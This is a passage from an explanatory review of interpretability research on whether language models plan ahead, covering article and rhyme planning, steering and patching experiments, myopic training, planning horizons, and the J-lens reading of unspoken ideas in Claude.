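In the 14B model, all the steps happen at the word "is", within one forward pass. The description activates features for accountants, which activate features that favour words starting with "acc" and others that favour "an". To test whether such planning features matter, the researchers set them to zero in examples that a model got right, and the probability of the correct article fell. In examples it got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five, and the probability rose sharply. Boosting random features did not help. The effects of zeroing and boosting the planning features were almost entirely confined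 to "an", and the default article, "a", doesn't seem to need a plan.

The interventions also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they have part of the mechanism. When these models fail to predict "an" where it is needed, far fewer of their planning features are active than when they predict it correctly.

The accountant features raise the score of "an" largely through the features for "an" in between, not just directly because the two words often go together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features again while freezing all the others, so that only direct effects remained. The effect was much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as good.

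Or perhaps the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, with "an" as its first piece. A second task makes this less likely. The model reads "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and must choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. "Is 1" is not much of a fixed phrase, yet the models from 8B upwards always chose the right verb, and intervening on features for the number changed the verb. The smaller models could do the subtraction, but the answer did not affect their choice of verb, and they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

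The skill doesn't carry over to every similar task. In a Spanish version, which requires choosing between *el* and *la*, the Qwen-3 models had few planning features and interventions had little effect. In Chinese, the noun determines which measure word comes before it, much as English uses "loaf" with "bread". Swapping planning features between ten such sentences produced the expected measure word in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and up to 52% in larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan case by case, starting with the cases that matter most for predicting text.

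In these tasks the planned word is only two tokens away, and a single forward pass picks it and adjusts the article to match. This is latent planning by the definition above, but the tasks hardly test whether a model can hold a plan, let alone revise one.

### Rhymes that arrive late

Couplets require the model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines and had the other models complete them. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and at least a matching vowel about 80%.

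But the mechanism looked different from Claude's. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen-3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It started the second line with little sign of a plan. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought the "-ayed" sound forward and led to "laid". When the researchers strengthened these features too soon, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens early, sometimes several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

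So the model works out the rhyme from the earlier text when the rhyme is due, which the earlier sections call regeneration.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen turned down the rhyme features at the end of the first line and turned up the features for a different rhyme. This steering switched the 8B and 14B models to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a good rate given how often they rhyme at all. The words before the rhyme changed too, but backward planning also requires those words to suit the new rhyme. To check this, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering, then had the model finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the steered wording had not prepared for it any better than the original.

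In some couplets, the 14B model seemed to plan a short phrase ahead. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Using such features to steer neutral story openings produced sentences like "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14B model, only 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense, and had wording adapted to that word.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage models to plan backward. A model that fails to predict "an" is still given "an" from the training text before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output do have to continue from their mistakes, and may learn to plan more. All the models in these rhyme studies are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and planning increased with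 size within the Qwen-3 family, so the results may well understate how much current models plan.

### Planning and improvising in one small model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) wanted a test for planning that works for any text and any distance. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, break a model's activations into many rarely active parts. Suppose the model is about to write token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$. A feature counts as a plan for $y_m$ if it meets two conditions.

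*Future-token encoding* means that the feature points towards the later word, $y_m$. Each feature $f$ in layer $\ell$ adds a direction $W_\ell[f]$ to the residual stream. The feature passes if the model's output matrix turns this direction into a list of words with $y_m$ near the top.

*Precursor influence* means that the feature affects the model's output before $y_m$ is due. To test this, the researchers subtract $\alpha W_\ell[f]$ from the stream at an earlier token and let the model continue. The subtraction must change the next token and at least one token between that one and $y_m$, and it must make $y_m$ disappear.

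If a feature points to $y_m$ but has an effect only immediately before it, the model is improvising. Some cases cannot be classified, either because $y_m$ already appears in the prompt or because the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B (trained further to follow requests) wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed both tests at any point in the line. Features pointing to "habit" had an effect only at the last step, where the sound of "grab it" combined with the compulsion in "had to". The odd phrase "a crunchy habit" is consistent with the model writing a line about food and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

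*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports a similar result for the base version of the same model, although it at first described this as a replication of the Claude finding. The prompt ended with "And found a hidden passage", where the model would normally choose a rhyme for "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that rhyme and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million except at the last token, where it rose to 46%. A corrected version from July 2026 reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect. The last token comes directly before the rhyme, so the result doesn't count as planning under Hanna and Ameisen's first condition.

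Jacopin describes an early commitment that no later layer corrects, even when it is wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, rhyme words become readable in layer 14 and remain so up to the output. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, they appear in layers 11 to 14 and then fade. If Jacopin is right, this is evidence against revision, but only across the layers of a single forward pass.

Gemma-2-2B seems to plan ahead when writing some computer programs. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 beginner's Python exercises that the instruction-tuned model solves. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and gave the other 36 neither label. One of the planned solutions sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which Python numbers as item 1. After naming the list, the model writes a comma, which makes sense only if a sorting rule follows. A feature for the coming "1" was already active. When the researchers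 suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

Another example is less convincing. The model computes a tetrahedral number with the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, and the paper traces its plan for the "2" back to the word "find", 18 tokens into the prompt. The prompts open with the same stock phrases, and "find" seems to come before any mention of which number to find, so the model could hardly have planned for this formula at that token. The feature may affect the result for some other reason and still pass both tests.

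The base model solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral numbers exercise, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula, and it followed the wrong formula. When researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model produced the correct formula. Instruction tuning may therefore help a model choose between plans it can already form.

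### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a much simpler method, which let them cover 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the hidden states at one position over 85 lines of each kind and took the difference:

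$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

The researchers added this vector at one token of a new first line, in one layer, and then let the model write the second line.

After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In all the models except two base models that rhyme poorly anyway, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

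To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to supply the missing word. For example, the model saw only "Soaring above bathed in a golden", where the missing word was "light". In every model, the supplied word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the second lines had been leading towards their rhymes. Lines written under steering led towards the new rhyme about as well.

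This is better evidence of backward planning than Hanna and Ameisen found, although both studies include Qwen-3 models. The tests may explain the difference. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the line, and strong steering towards a rhyme could hide a small advantage in the wording. Maar and colleagues removed everything except the wording. Their test can detect slight preparation, such as an adjective that suits "light", so a model can pass it without planning the whole line.

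Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B also seem to plan mainly for a sound rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer them towards "night" rather than "light", the probability moved by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had features for two specific words.

The researchers also steered answers to questions, using pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart" that take different articles. In all 23 models, the article shifted to suit the new noun before the model wrote that noun. In a harder example, they asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if 4 out of 7 are lost, with an answer starting "Now there". Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" themselves, without steering, the model never wrote "1", so steering had changed the number as well as the verb.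 This example was unusually clear, though, as steering turned "3" into "1" only about 9% of the time over the whole test set.

### Information that most models do not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the prompt a model keeps information about its upcoming rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the word that would end the second line. The probes were much more accurate at the line break than at the tokens after it, at least in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

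The researchers then used patching to test whether the models rely on this information. One prompt ended its first line with "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and another replaced "fright" with "fear". The researchers copied hidden states from the second run into the first and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". After one successful patch, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the states in all layers at one position.

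| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies much on the line break. Probes can read rhyme information there in the other large models, but their second line depends on the last word of the first. The information at the line break may be a by-product of attention to that word. Ma and Rui used just five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples of each, so the exact percentages are rough, but the contrast between the models is much larger than the uncertainty.

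Patching one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, shows that the position controlling the rhyme changes partway through the model. In the early layers, changing the state at "fright", the last word before the line break, switches the rhyme, and changing the state at the line break has no effect. Around layer 30 this reverses. By layer 33, patching the line break alone switches the rhyme 63% of the time. Attention in the layers just before this copies the rhyme from "fright" to the line break, and in higher layers the later tokens mostly get it from the line break.

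Five attention heads, in layers 28 and 30, do most of the copying. At the line break, three of them give at least 95% of their attention to the last word. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. Ma and Rui also patched all five together, changing only the information they carried from the last word to the line break. This switched the rhyme 57% of the time, nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads or the MLPs at the line break had no effect.

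The handoff moves the rhyme to another token without changing it, so if this is a plan, the model copies it once and then keeps it.

### Last word or line break

The two studies seem to disagree, since one finds planning in 23 models and the other finds a site for it in only one. The difference between steering and patching could explain part of this. A steering vector is often stronger than anything in the model's normal run, so a position can respond to it even if the model doesn't usually rely on that position. If patching a position leaves the rhyme unchanged, the model must be getting the rhyme from somewhere else.

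That is not the main reason here. Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering vectors like those of Maar and colleagues and found the same pattern. At the line break, steering produced the new rhyme 85 to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B and had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues report similar results. In their experiments, steering worked on the last word of the first line in every model, but at the line break it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2-9B.

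So the data largely agree, and the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. A vector added to "wing" in a low layer may make the model treat "wing" as a word that sounds like "light". A model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line, by attending back to "wing", would then choose the wrong one without having planned anything. Steering at the first line's last word is therefore weak evidence for a stored plan. The deleted-first-line test avoids this objection because it measures whether the words in the second line lead to the rhyme. Most plausibly, many models prepare for the rhyme at least a little, but most of these do so by attending to the rhyme word as they write, and only a few store a separate record at the line break.

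Even in those few, the record isn't the only source. Gemma3 27B still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to either the line break or the first line's last word, but performance collapsed when they blocked both. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads that read from both positions carried between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually influenced the output only near the end of the second line, which fits the late lookup in Qwen-3.

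### When the text rules out the plan

Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write "habit" instead. But "habit" was already active at the line break as a second candidate, so the model may have fallen back on it rather than revised its plan. A test of revision needs something in the text that makes the old target unsuitable.

In a side experiment, Hanna and Ameisen gave models prompts that ended in the wrong article. For example, "accountant" no longer fits after "Someone who handles financial records is a". With the correct article, the Qwen-3 models above 4B gave the expected noun more than 80% of the time. With the wrong one, even the best models gave it only 30 to 40% of the time. So the models sometimes still write the expected noun, as in "a accountant", but more often they write something else.

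In the version with dogs, when the researchers supplied "is" although several dogs were left, Qwen-3 14B and 32B tended to answer "1", which fits the verb but is the wrong count. The smaller models gave the correct number even though it didn't agree with the verb. Gemma3 27B also didn't match its output to the verb in the example with the keys.

The larger Qwen-3 models evidently give up a target when the text contradicts it, but they could arrive at the new word in two ways. The model might start from "accountant" and move to a similar profession that takes "a", which would be revision. Or it might use the description again, together with the article, to pick a noun as if for the first time, which would be regeneration. To test which happens, an experimenter could replace "accountant" with another profession in the hidden states at "is", leave the description unchanged, and then supply an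 article that rules out both professions. The model's next choice should resemble the inserted profession if it revises, but should still fit someone who handles financial records if it regenerates. None of these studies included that experiment.

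## How far ahead the plan reaches, and whether it is stored or remade

The couplets in the last section are short, with the rhyme coming about eight tokens after the line break on average in Ma and Rui's experiments. Those studies show that a hidden state can contain information about a word several tokens early, but not how far ahead such information usually reaches or why it is there. Training may have shaped the model to prepare the rhyme in advance. Or the model may have computed the same numbers to predict the next token, and they also turned out to be useful for later ones.

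### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) names two explanations for why a model's computation at one token can help at a later one. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something only because it will help at the later token. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what it needs to predict the next token, and the result also happens to help later.

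Training could produce either. It measures the model's error, or loss, at every position and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. Write $\theta_i$ for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$. The adjustment follows the gradient

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \geq i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ carry errors from later predictions back through attention, so they change what earlier positions compute to help later ones. *Myopic training* leaves out the $j > i$ terms. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but training did not optimize those states for later use. If it predicts text as well as a normal model, then breadcrumbs, the features each position computes for its own prediction, are enough for later predictions too. The difference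 in loss between the two models is the *myopia gap*.

Wu and colleagues first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer reads a random number $x_n$. Usually it only has to repeat the number, but with probability $p$ it has to output $\sin(10x)$ summed over the ten previous numbers. Computing ten sines in one layer is hard for a small network, but if every position computes its own sine in the first layer, the second layer only has to add them up.

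The normally trained models computed the sines in advance, even when few would be needed. With $p = 0.01$, about 90% of the sines are never needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), yet the normal model's loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache.

Language models seem to do little planning ahead on ordinary text, at least when they are small. The researchers trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design on passages of 64 tokens. The normal model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and one that could not read earlier positions 5.33. Myopic training therefore made the correct token about 11% less likely on average, while removing the past made it 87% less likely. Most of what this model gains from earlier positions must therefore be available as breadcrumbs.

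Pre-caching could also make next-token prediction worse, because a position that computes information for later tokens has less capacity for its own prediction. To measure this effect, Wu and colleagues trained another model to predict only the next token, using the normal model's hidden states for earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normal model's, so pre-caching made the normal model's next-token predictions very little worse.

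The myopia gap grew with size in Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and was no longer negligible in the largest. This early work used short texts and models that are tiny by the standards of late 2026. Later researchers have mostly looked for plans inside models that were already trained, and they also tend to find more planning in larger models, as with the Qwen-3 family.

The myopia gap does not measure latent planning. When Qwen-3 14B represents "accountant" at the word "is", that representation helps it choose "an" as the next token. A myopic model could learn to do the same, so the representation could be a breadcrumb and still count as a plan. The stored sines, by contrast, are clearly pre-cached but are not a plan for any particular output. A rhyme stored at a line break may be both a plan and pre-cached, if it does little to predict the first word of the new line.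 None of the couplet studies described here tested this with myopic training.

### Measuring the horizon

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how far ahead a prompt's hidden states contain information about what the model will do. They wanted to avoid probes because a probe's error depends partly on how hard its target is to predict. For example, if the target is always zero, a probe gets a perfect score even though the hidden states contain no information about it.

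Their method has three steps. First, a compression network takes the hidden states at all the prompt's tokens, in every layer but the last, and assigns the whole set to one of 256 codes. In one task, this reduces about 135,000 numbers to a single code. A decoder must be able to roughly rebuild the numbers from the code, which forces similar sets of states to share one. Second, another network assigns the final-layer state at a later token to one of 64 codes. That state determines which token the model will probably write next. Third, the researchers count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the *mutual information*:

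$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\, \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $A$ is the prompt's code and $B$ is the later token's. The result is zero if each later code is equally common after every prompt code, and it rises the more the prompt's code narrows down the later one. The researchers divide the result by the highest value in the same experiment, so the scaled value shows how information changes with distance but not the total amount.

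Compression this severe loses a lot. On the shorter of two path-finding tasks, the rebuilt prompt states differed from the originals by 75% of the originals' size. But the method ranked the cases correctly on artificial data where the researchers knew the true mutual information.

They trained models with GPT-3 Small's architecture from scratch on each task. In the first task, the model completed sentences of 16 to 67 tokens from an artificial grammar. The mutual information between the prompt and the generated tokens was highest for the first token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. A model more than twice the size showed the same rapid decline. The *planning horizon*, the distance over which the prompt's states remain informative, was therefore short.

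The plan reached further ahead when the model had to find a path from node 1 to node 2 in a network of numbered nodes, given a prompt that listed the connections in random order. In the short version, a correct path has two nodes in between, as in 1, 11, 8, 2. The model's internal states at the prompt were more informative about the second of these nodes than the first. In the long version, with four nodes in between, they stayed fairly informative about all four.

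Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might. The short version also has a simpler explanation. The goal always has exactly two neighbours, while the start has at least four. A model that only identifies the goal's neighbours can narrow the second node to two candidates without tracing a path.

The researchers also trained some models to predict several tokens at once, which one might expect to lengthen the horizon. This made no consistent difference across tasks, though the decline on the grammar task became slightly slower.

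### Routes the model did not take

To test whether the models represent more than one plan, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built every network with two correct routes that share no intermediate nodes, and at least one decoy path that leaves the start but never reaches the goal. They looked only at problems the model solved, and compared how much its internal states on the prompt revealed about the correct route it did not write and about a decoy.

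| Task and training | Information about the unused route, relative to the decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Short, next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short, several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long, next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long, several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The unused route was better represented than the decoy in every case, though only modestly in the long version. The decoy's connections also appear in the prompt, so the difference must come from something the model has worked out about the network, not just from certain numbers appearing in the text.

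The model may not have worked out a whole second route. The unused route includes a neighbour of the goal and the decoy doesn't, so a model that only marks the goal's neighbours would also score above 1. Because the measurement comes from the prompt, before the model has written its first step, it doesn't show whether the model keeps the second option after choosing. It shows only that both options are present when the model chooses, much as "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

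### Exact words and whole answers

For ordinary text, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not plot a comparable horizon. They divided the preceding text into blocks of 16 tokens and tested which blocks were most informative about the next output of an eight-layer model trained on web pages. The most recent block was the most informative, and older blocks were less informative but still contributed. The paper attributes most of the recent block's contribution to its final token, but this conclusion does not follow, because the formula in its appendix subtracts the wrong term and computes how much the final token adds to the fifteen before it.

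Using probes, Ma and Rui found a limit of about eight tokens, which is still the best figure for how far ahead a model plans exact words in prose. But a model could represent general properties of its answer before settling on the exact words, just as a writer can know that a paragraph will be short and end in a joke without knowing its eighth word.

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) looks for such properties. It trains probes to predict attributes of the whole answer, such as its length, from the hidden states of the prompt, before the model generates any of the answer. If the probes give non-trivial predictions, the paper concludes that the model is planning its response.

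Hanna and Ameisen's objection that predictable output need not be planned applies partly to this work. A yes-or-no question usually gets a shorter answer than a request for an essay, so a probe that detects the type of request can predict length quite well, even if the model has no target length and simply stops when the answer is complete. Showing that the model has a target would require intervening on its hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen raise the same objection to work by Nicky Pochinkov, who tried to decode the topic of an upcoming paragraph from the hidden states just before it.

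Their experiment with animals in children's stories, described in the last section, tested this kind of probing. Replacing the last token's states with those from another prompt changed the animal to *any* other animal in fewer than 30% of cases, but the first word of the new sentence always came from the other prompt. The states at that token therefore controlled the next word, but mostly did not control the animal that a probe could read from them.

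### Blocking the plan but not the text

Even when a state controls a later word, the model may not be relying on a stored plan throughout. It could compute the plan once and reuse the result at later tokens, or it could remake the plan from the text at those tokens, which earlier sections call regeneration. Mutual information can't distinguish these cases, because the early and late states both derive from the same prompt and so share information either way.

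Blocking attention can help show whether a plan is stored or remade. Suppose a first line ends in "fright" and the model has a record of the rhyme at the line break. An experimenter lets the model read the first line normally, then sets attention to the line break to zero for every token of the second line, in every layer. The second line can still attend to "fright", but not to the record. If the rhyme disappears, the model was depending on the record.

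If the rhyme survives, the model may have remade it from "fright", or it may have a second copy somewhere. To help distinguish these, the experimenter can apply the complementary block, which hides "fright" from the second line but leaves the line break readable. The model has already processed "fright" at the line break, so a rhyme stored there would still be available.

Maar and colleagues ran essentially this pair of blocks on Gemma3 27B. The table compares their results with each account's predictions.

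| What the second line cannot read | If the model uses only the stored record | If the model only remakes the rhyme from "fright" | Gemma3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line break | Rhyme lost | Rhyme survives | Survives |
| The rhyme word | Rhyme survives | Rhyme lost | Survives |
| Both | Rhyme lost | Rhyme lost | Lost |

Neither account fits all three rows. The model can use the stored record but doesn't need it. The blocks don't show which source it uses when both are available, because in a normal run both give the same rhyme.

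To tell whether a model uses the rhyme recorded at the line break or works it out again from the original word, an experimenter has to make the two disagree. Ma and Rui do this by patching in a record of a different rhyme at the line break while leaving the original word readable. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of samples, as the last section reported, so it usually relies on the record when the two conflict. The other 13 models each switched in at most 7% of samples, so they mostly rely on the word.

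Ma and Rui caution that the record at the line break might influence the model only when someone inserts it artificially. The blocking experiment makes that less likely, because the model kept rhyming from its own unaltered record after it lost access to the word. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that Gemma-3-27B normally uses a stored rhyme and has the word itself as a backup.

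The record also seems to stay where it is. Replacing the states in all layers at any one of the tested tokens after the line break never switched the rhyme in any of Ma and Rui's models. If the plan were copied from each word of the second line to the next, at least some of these replacements should have switched the rhyme.

An example from Gemma2 9B fits this. After a first line ending in "brick", the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring" and was about to continue with "every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered the line break towards rhymes with "rain", the model favoured "sun and rain" instead. They measured this by subtracting the score of the first token of "every trick" from that of "sun and rain". The difference was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. Then they ran the model without steering and copied in only the output of two attention heads at "enduring" from the steered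 run. The difference rose to 4.61, which is 89% of the rise that steering produced. The words in between came from the unsteered run and carried no information about "rain", so almost all the information about the rhyme must have reached "enduring" directly from the end of the first line.

In the Qwen-3 models, the evidence favours a plan that is remade rather than stored. Hanna and Ameisen found the five attention heads in each model that seemed most involved in attending back to the rhyme. They redirected these heads from the end of the first line to a token at the start of the text. They used only couplets that the models had rhymed correctly, and in the larger models accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. These models evidently need to attend back to the first line while writing the second. But the redirection hides both the rhyme word and anything stored with it, so this test alone can't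 rule out a stored plan.

None of these tests is decisive, mainly because a rhyme is too easy to remake. A model that loses its record of the sound can get it again by rereading one word in the text, "fright". A better test would use a choice that the text leaves open. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could end its line about the carrot with "rabbit" or "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it". An experimenter could take many runs in which the model's states at the line break favour one of the two words, then hide the line break from the second line. If the model remakes its plan, it has to choose again, and the new choice should no longer depend on which word the hidden states favoured. If the model still ends the line with the favoured word more often than chance, it must have stored the choice somewhere else too, and the experimenter can look for that second copy. The experimenter would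 have to supply the same first word of the second line in every run, because the model produces that word at the line break and it could reveal the original choice.

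## Holding an unspoken idea in mind during another task

A planned rhyme helps a model write the line it is working on. People can also think about something unrelated to what they are writing, such as lunch while copying out an address. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports something similar in Claude, whose hidden states can represent a fruit or the answer to a sum while it copies a sentence that mentions neither.

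### Reading words from a hidden state

The paper's main tool is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. A tiny change to the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final-layer states at that position and later ones. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of these effects, and each entry is the rate at which one number in a final state changes with one number in $h_{\ell,t}$.

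The effects in a single prompt depend on what the model is doing there. In a question about legs, for example, a representation of a spider may push the model towards "8". Averaging over many unrelated prompts mostly cancels such special uses and leaves the general tendency to make the model say "spider". The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, pairing each position $t$ with itself and every later position $s$. With $p$ for the prompt and $L$ for the final layer, the averaged matrix is

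$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\, s \geq t}{\text{mean}}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own output matrix, $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the *readout*. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

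A probe needs labeled examples of one chosen fact, whereas the J-lens needs no labels and covers the whole vocabulary. It also improves on two older tools. The *logit lens* applies $W_U$ directly to the hidden state, and its readouts are mostly noise in earlier layers. The *tuned lens* learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to skip the steps in between. On a prompt whose answer is "red", the J-lens lists "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers go by. The tuned lens lists "red" from layer 38 onwards. (The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.)

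Each vocabulary token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so a mixture of all of them could produce any hidden state. The *J-space* therefore includes only the hidden states that a small number of them, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. Readouts start to make sense about a third of the way through the model, and from about layer 92 they mostly show the next token.

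To test whether the model uses a word in the readout, the researchers swap it for another. They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, work out how much of each the hidden state contains, and exchange the two amounts:

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which recovers the amount of each vector in the state, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap subtracts 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". The part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same. After this swap, the model's answer to the question about legs changes from 8 to 6.

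### Citrus fruit and a crooked painting

In the first holding experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They took a readout at "ook", the middle piece of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word in a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared below it. The readout from other layers included words for the mental task itself, such as "imagine" and "thinking". In the last few layers, "edly", the next piece of the word, replaced these words.

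In another version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the token "ook", the readout showed "arithmetic" in lower layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in higher ones. The copied sentence was unaffected.

The researchers ran many such trials and counted one as a success if the target was the top word at any layer of any copied token. Trials with no instruction almost never succeeded. Telling the model to think about the target led to success in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. Telling it to ignore the target led to success much less often, but still more often than giving no instruction.

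Another comparison weakens the claim that the models hold ideas on request. Mentioning the target in the prompt without any instruction put it in the readout in most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model *not* to think about the target left it at about the same level as a bare mention, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Only wording that called the target irrelevant pushed it well below that level. The models evidently have some control, but it shows more clearly when they suppress an idea than when they sustain one.

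The model can also use an unspoken idea to avoid saying it. In one test, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France without naming it, and the model had to name a country that the sentence did not describe. Removing the "France" vector from layers 38 to 54 made the model about five times as likely to wrongly answer "France". The same removal hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to.

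The model could do all of this without carrying the idea from word to word, because the instruction stays in the prompt and the model can attend back to "citrus fruits" at every word it copies. The sum is harder to explain this way, because "seven" appears nowhere in the text. The steps from "nine" to "seven" at "ook" suggest that the model works out the sum again at that token, but copying "seven" from an earlier token could produce the same pattern. If "seven" first forms in a high layer, it can reach "ook" only at an even higher layer, so the readout would show "nine" before "seven" either way.

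When the model had to hold two things in mind at once, each appeared in the readout at some tokens and not others. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals, both appeared at "ook" and neither at "on", two tokens later. When it was given fruit and the sum together, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on". Across trials, two held concepts appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance, but a concept and a computed answer did so only 9% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. When the model also had to hold a concept, the answer to the sum appeared somewhere in the sentence in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

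An instruction to imagine something may also change less than it seems to. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "Python" rose sharply in the readout. They also used a probe that separates real Python from other code, with its J-space part removed. Real Python moved this probe strongly, but the instruction barely moved it. The same was true when the model had to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, or that a noun was a verb. In these tests, the model seems to have added a label to its representation of the text without reworking the representation to match, whereas a person who pictures a red door as blue presumably changes more than a label.

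### Twenty-one, forty-two, forty-nine

Silent arithmetic shows most clearly how one unspoken result leads to another. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. At the final token, the first intermediate result, 21, reaches the top of the readout around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the last few layers.

To check that the model uses these numbers, the researchers replaced each one with another value at a single layer by adding the difference between the model's average states for the two values. Replacing 21 changed the answer only when done around layer 71, replacing 42 only around layer 79, and replacing 49 only near the last layer.

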